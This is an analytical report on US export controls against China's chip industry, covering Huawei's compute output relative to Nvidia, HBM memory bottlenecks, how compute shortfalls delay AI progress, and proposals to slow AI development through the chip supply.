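Studies find that Chinese companies facing export restrictions did more research in some cases and less in others. In 2006, the US government drafted a rule on exports to China of goods with military uses, then dropped 18 of the 77 product categories before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only goods in the dropped categories.

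Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent, and imports from all countries by 55 percent, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. The affected companies raised research spending by 49 percent and filed 41 percent more patents, while their sales fell by 3.4 percent. Their Chinese suppliers filed 361 percent more patents on the restricted technologies, but they started from almost none, so the increase amounts to about seven extra patents a year for every 100 suppliers. When the researchers compared pairs of very similar companies, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

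Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found the opposite for companies on the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. Listed Chinese companies filed 9.9 percent fewer patents, or 14 percent fewer after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors. Patenting rose modestly in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields.

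The two results are compatible because the 2007 rule took away goods, while an Entity List entry can also drive away research partners. Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention, since a company that can't sell in the United States has little reason to patent there. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that in restricted fields, Chinese filings at the US patent office fell by 9 to 40 percent compared with Chinese filings at European and international offices. The study attributes the decline to the shrinking US market.

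Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, followed 149 listed companies and estimated that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent. Electronics and computer companies lost revenue sooner than others. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, but the sample included only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, so it would miss those that failed quickly.

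Albertson and colleagues also cite several studies in which listed companies patented more or devoted a larger share of revenue to research. A larger share may still be less money if revenue falls. A company that spends 10 percent of its revenue on research and then loses 58 percent of that revenue has to raise the share to 24 percent to spend as much as before, unless the state makes up the difference.

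### Whether extra effort closes the gap

China set out to replace foreign chip suppliers before the main controls began. Its chip fund was five years old when the Dutch EUV license lapsed in 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists slowing this drive for self-sufficiency among the US controls' aims. The controls therefore do not explain everything that Chinese toolmakers have achieved since.

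The controls probably increased China's effort to build substitutes, but a country can work harder on a substitute and still be worse off for years without the original. Suppose China would have needed 20 years to build a good EUV machine if it could still buy them from ASML. A ban makes it work 50 percent faster, so it needs about 13 years. Critics can point out that the ban brought the Chinese machine forward by about seven years, while supporters can reply that China had no such machine for 13. The seven-year gain is also a high estimate, since more money doesn't shorten every experiment.

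Evidence of harm to American companies is also mixed. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, models how losing Chinese customers would reduce chipmakers' revenue and then their research. It describes a full separation of the two markets, which goes further than the present controls. CEPA cites a New York Federal Reserve estimate that controls reduced the market value of US companies by $130 billion. That figure reflects investors' fears as well as companies' losses. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence of harm to innovation. The AI boom may have hidden some of the damage by giving these companies other customers.

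### A threat, a short cut or a lasting ban

A threat leaves prices low, so private investors have little reason to build a substitute. A threat works best when the other side has to decide quickly, as Japan did over the fishing captain in 2010. Gholz concluded from that episode, in a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, that even a near-monopoly may provide only fleeting leverage. Repeated threats weaken that leverage further, because governments start paying for substitutes themselves.

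A government that briefly cuts supply can do most of the damage before new plants open. When its cheap material returns, the companies that invested in those plants may fail, leaving buyers as dependent as before. A company with a price floor is much harder to drive out this way. MP will get $110 per kilogram even if China sells for half that, and American taxpayers will cover the difference.

A lasting ban does more harm at first than one that may end, but it also gives investors a reason to fund a substitute if one can be built within a few years. This applies to gallium, provided investors believe the high prices will last. A substitute for EUV machines takes longer to build, so the United States and its allies can keep their ban for a decade or more before Chinese machines weaken it. Lifting the ban after that would probably win back few customers, because Beijing could still tell its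 fabs to buy domestic machines.

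## From fewer or weaker chips to slower AI development

Governments deny China the best lithography machines partly to hold back its AI. This works only if the lack of machines leaves China with fewer or weaker chips, and if that in turn slows its AI developers. So far the effect on AI development has been much smaller than the effect on chips. Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, but the best Chinese model that anyone can download is only about three months behind the best closed models on the market.

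### How far a shortage sets compute back

When chip production stops, the AI chips already in data centers keep running, but AI developers lose the growth in computing power they expected. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, total computing power doubles every nine months, and chips sold in the past year provide about 60 percent of it.

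A brief stoppage delays the growth of compute by no more than its own length, as long as the factories survive and restart at full speed. If every AI chip factory in the world closed for three months, later growth would come three months late at worst. If companies kept building new factories during the stoppage, production would restart at the level it would have reached anyway, and only three months' worth of chips would be missing. Compute would then be about six weeks behind schedule a year after the stoppage began, and less than three weeks behind after two years.

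For a lasting shortfall, the delay is:

delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

Here k is the factor by which compute falls short, g is the factor by which compute grows each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a country has a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have, and compute triples each year, the delay is ln 5 ÷ ln 3, or about 1.5 years. If compute grows at the measured rate of 2.5 times a year, the delay is about 1.8 years. The table gives more examples, including fivefold growth, because Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about that fast since 2020.

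| Compute available | Delay if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Delay if it grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of normal | 3 months | Under 2 months |
| Half | 9 months | 5 months |
| A fifth | 21 months | 12 months |
| A tenth | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| A twenty-fifth | 3.5 years | 2 years |

Faster growth shortens the delay, although developers also miss more progress in each month of it.

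Chips already installed reduce the delay at first. If a country's purchases of new chips fell to a fifth of normal, its total compute would be about nine months behind after one year and 15 months behind after two, and would approach the full 21 months only later. A restriction that lowers the growth rate is worse in the long run because the delay keeps increasing. If growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, compute would be almost three years behind after five years.

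### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

In a 2026 study of Huawei's plans up to 2031, Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips the company could make from each source of memory it had:

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
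| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. To account for speed, the study divides each chip's calculations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s, or 3.8 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. At the top of the study's range, the share is 6 percent. The real gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of each chip's capacity unused.

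If China had only Huawei's chips and the United States only Nvidia's, a 26-fold shortfall would put China about three and a half years behind.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gave similar figures a little earlier. In its high-output scenario, Huawei makes about 5 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In the middle scenario, Huawei makes less than 3 percent as much in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. McGuire wants the United States to keep its export controls, and these figures support that case. But the high-output scenario assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate McGuire knew of, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many.

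Patel and colleagues were far more optimistic about China's fabs. In September 2025, they estimated that the fabs could supply processors for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Those chips would equal about 3.8 million H100s, or a sixth of Nvidia's output, and would cut the delay from three and a half years to two. But Patel and colleagues expected Chinese companies to make only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei could reach the larger figure only with much more HBM, so the analysts agree that it will be far behind Nvidia in 2026.

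### Why memory became the limit

Processors and HBM go into an accelerator in fixed proportions. Huawei's 910C accelerator contains two processors and eight stacks of HBM. With 10 million processors and 2 million stacks, Huawei could finish only 250,000 910Cs, and more processors would not increase that number.

Processors were the bigger worry at first. Huawei got around this by having TSMC make more than 2.9 million of them in violation of export controls, while SMIC increased production. Foreign HBM was still available through the end of 2024, because the United States did not announce controls until December 2 and gave companies the rest of the month to comply. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. China collected about 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use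 up its share in 2026. By 2025, Chinese negotiators were asking Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

HBM is hard to copy because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If a stack has 12 layers and each has a 97 percent chance of being good, 69 percent of stacks work. At 89 percent, only 25 percent do.

The Chinese memory maker CXMT may be near the lower figure. Popa (2026) in *CXMT to start AI memory production* relays a Reuters report from October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT still planned to start production within two months. In late November, Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. The estimate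 of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026 may therefore be too high. Without those accelerators, Huawei's output would fall from 3.8 to 3.3 percent of Nvidia's.

Huawei has responded to the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) much as other companies responded to shortages of gas or metal. It gets some of its HBM from smugglers, who have used Hong Kong and decoy processors to get it into China, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). Huawei has also told some customers to find their own HBM.

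Huawei instead accepts a quality loss for half of its planned 2026 output. The 950PR's memory holds as much data as the 910C's but moves it half as fast. Huawei aims the chip at the first stage of answering a request, when an AI model reads the user's text. That stage takes a lot of calculation for each byte the chip fetches from memory. Writing the answer is harder for such a chip because the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory.

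The shortage has also raised prices for buyers. Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). At that price, Nvidia's B300 performs about six times as many calculations per dollar as the 950DT, compared with 3.4 times at the $20,000 Epoch AI assumed. Customers have few domestic alternatives. Huawei's 910C had sold out by August, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026).

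Memory should become less of a problem as CXMT expands. For its longer forecast, Epoch AI counts only accelerators with Chinese HBM. It starts from a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will process 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It then adjusts for yield, the five months it takes to turn a wafer into a finished accelerator, and the share that goes to Huawei's Chinese competitors.

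| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |

The 2026 gap is much larger than 26-fold because this forecast leaves out stockpiled and smuggled HBM and the 750,000 chips that use slower memory.

By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors would hold it back almost as much as its lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei could use more processors per gigabyte of HBM, but SMIC's supply of wafers might then become the limit. Even if Huawei spent more than $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies could supply, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

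### Chinese models are only months behind

In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors but only level with China in AI models, although one might expect such a large gap in compute to produce a large gap in models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, it takes the score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days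 behind, even though no export control limits Amazon's access to chips.

Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Both measurements are far from the three and a half years that Huawei's output would suggest.

### Imported, rented and smuggled chips

Much of the difference arises because Chinese developers don't depend on Huawei alone. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) finds that more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. Nvidia legally delivered about a million processors to China in 2024, and those chips still work. Chinese companies can also rent American chips from cloud providers, which US rules allowed when McGuire wrote.

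*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a better idea of total computing power. In its data, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15 percent. This fivefold gap corresponds to a delay of 21 months, half the delay estimated from Huawei's output alone. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The imported chips will help less each year. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a fixed stock of chips loses more than 60 percent of its share in a year. New Nvidia chips could make up for this. McGuire calculated that 3 million Nvidia H200s would give China more compute than it could otherwise make in any year until 2028 or 2029. But both governments have made the chips hard to buy. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States requires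 Chinese customers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. A company that obeys both rules can't use an H200 anywhere. Nvidia has stopped counting on data-center sales in China.

Switching to Chinese chips has been difficult for developers. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete the training, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan said it had trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

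DeepSeek itself may be ready to try again. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site would use a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that an existing Huawei data center in the same region has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equal to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts that at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center. A gigawatt of the same equipment would equal about 480,000 H100s, more than half of Huawei's likely 2026 output.

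### Better algorithms and rivals' outputs

Developers can also reduce the compute they need. A new training method often spreads through published papers and through engineers who change jobs, so a follower can repeat a result with less compute than the leader used. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of h each year, and everyone learns of them immediately, the delay becomes:

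delay in years = ln k ÷ ln (g × h)

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a fivefold shortfall in compute causes a delay of 21 months. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the delay falls to about ten months. It would be longer if companies kept their methods secret, and shorter if Chinese developers invented their own.

Critics of Chinese developers point to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. This lets a developer benefit from a rival's compute without buying it. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress and credits the architecture of its Kimi K3 model.

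The second half of 2026 was a rough test of whether Chinese companies needed distillation. American companies strengthened their defenses against it, and for about two months no Chinese company released a leading model. Some people took this as proof that distillation had been essential. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. 佘 (2026) calls the model a direct counterexample in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary for the Chinese site ifeng. Raschka's figures support this, since Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out in July and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November.

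The test is weak because it rests on one model. Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defenses improved, or found a way past them. Still, the test is evidence that Chinese developers would probably have kept improving without fresh American outputs. Distillation better explains how a follower stays close than how it could take the lead, and no Chinese model has led this index.

### What the benchmarks leave out

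Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions, which developers can't study in advance. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

The choice of tests also affects comparisons over time. On a fixed set of tests, the best models eventually answer nearly everything correctly, so weaker models seem to catch up. SemiAnalysis adjusted for this by setting the best result of each period to 100, and open models still caught up a great deal. On this scale, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

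A model with high scores may still have weaknesses. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* judges closed models to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. It also expresses surprise that closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. Raschka compares only models on public sale, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

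A gap of 8 to 10 months is close to the 10 months that a fivefold shortfall would cause if algorithms improved threefold a year. The match is partly luck, because the threefold figure is an assumption and the fivefold shortfall dates from early 2025. But it suggests that imported chips and shared algorithms can explain most of the puzzle, and easier benchmarks much of the rest.

If this explanation is right, the gap between models should widen as China's imported chips age. With a 25-fold shortfall, the same formula gives a delay of 19 months. If Chinese models are still only three months behind in 2028 and Chinese companies have found no other large source of chips, compute will have mattered much less than supporters of the controls believe.

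### Compute for research and for users

A developer can match a rival's best model and still be held back by a lack of compute, because training that model is only one use for chips. Suppose an American company has 50 units of compute. It uses 4 to train its main model, 16 for experiments and 30 to serve users. A Chinese company with 10 units can also use 4 to train its main model, which leaves 3 for experiments and 3 for users. The two models might get similar scores, but the Chinese company can serve only a tenth as many people and run less than a fifth as many experiments.

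Moonshot ran into this limit in July 2026. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the compute to serve them (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the model's weights let other companies run it on their own chips, which spreads the model but earns Moonshot less than subscriptions would.

The shortage of compute for experiments may matter more in the long run, because developers find better algorithms through experiments. A follower can easily copy published methods, but it has fewer chances to discover new ones. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, according to McGuire.

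### Which restriction could slow AI everywhere

China's shortage has not reduced Nvidia's production. To slow AI development everywhere, a restriction has to cut off an input that all the leading chipmakers need and can't quickly get elsewhere. It would work fastest on an input that is already scarce. In 2025 the scarce inputs were HBM and advanced packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Processor supply was not limiting production, so chipmakers could have lost some processors without making fewer accelerators.

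Nvidia buys its HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If one of them stopped production, the other two would have little to spare. Nvidia could put less memory in each accelerator, as it is already doing with next year's flagship because memory is scarce and expensive. The accelerators would be less useful for large models, but Nvidia could sell more of them.

Restricting most of the gases and metals in the supply chain would have less effect than restricting other inputs. The loss of Qatar's helium in 2026 reduced supply worldwide but barely affected chip output, because chipmakers could outbid other users.

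Leading AI developers can protect themselves from a chip shortage by outbidding smaller companies. Epoch AI finds that they use only part of the world's AI compute and that their compute has been growing faster than the world total. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If world output of AI chips fell by 20 percent, the richest developers could still buy all the chips they wanted, and smaller companies would go without. This protection will shrink within a few years as the leading developers take a larger share of the total.

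If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, the effect on AI would build slowly, because fabs would keep using the machines they have. They could also shift some capacity from phone and laptop chips to AI chips. After that, chip output could grow only as fast as engineers improved the designs and got more wafers out of each machine. Growth would be slower, so the delay would lengthen every year. Nobody else is likely to sell EUV machines in volume before 2035, so of the restrictions considered here, this one could probably slow AI the most over a decade.

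### Proposals to slow AI through the chip supply

Some people who consider advanced AI dangerous want governments to limit it worldwide by controlling chips. Chips are easier to count than algorithms, and the countries that host the handful of companies supplying them could restrict the supply together. Such a plan depends on slow substitution, because it lasts only until a country outside the agreement can make enough chips of its own.

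China is the obvious candidate to supply substitutes. Suppose the United States and its allies agreed to freeze Nvidia's output at its 2026 level of 23 million H100-equivalents a year. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, about half to three quarters as many. That scenario assumes more memory capacity than other forecasters expect, but even half that chip output would weaken the agreement. The United States and its allies would have to bring China into the agreement or stop selling it the equipment it needs to expand production.

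A complete freeze on sales of new AI chips would still let developers use the chips they have and improve their algorithms. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, developers would get the equivalent of threefold annual growth in compute, compared with 7.5-fold when chips and algorithms improve together. The same gain would take almost twice as long. Progress might slow further because developers would have fewer chips for experiments. To slow it more than a freeze would, governments would have to control how developers use their existing chips.

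That would require knowing who uses them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't properly enforce even its current controls on China without a system for identifying customers. A worldwide limit would need similar information from every country with large data centers.

Narrower proposals that target only China have less time to work. Patel and colleagues want to stop CXMT from getting the tools that would convert its ordinary memory lines to HBM, and to apply the same rules to Chinese packaging companies. CXMT had already stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024, expecting such a ban. If CXMT expands as forecast, Nvidia's advantage in HBM will shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028, so most of the benefit of a new ban would have to come in the next two years.
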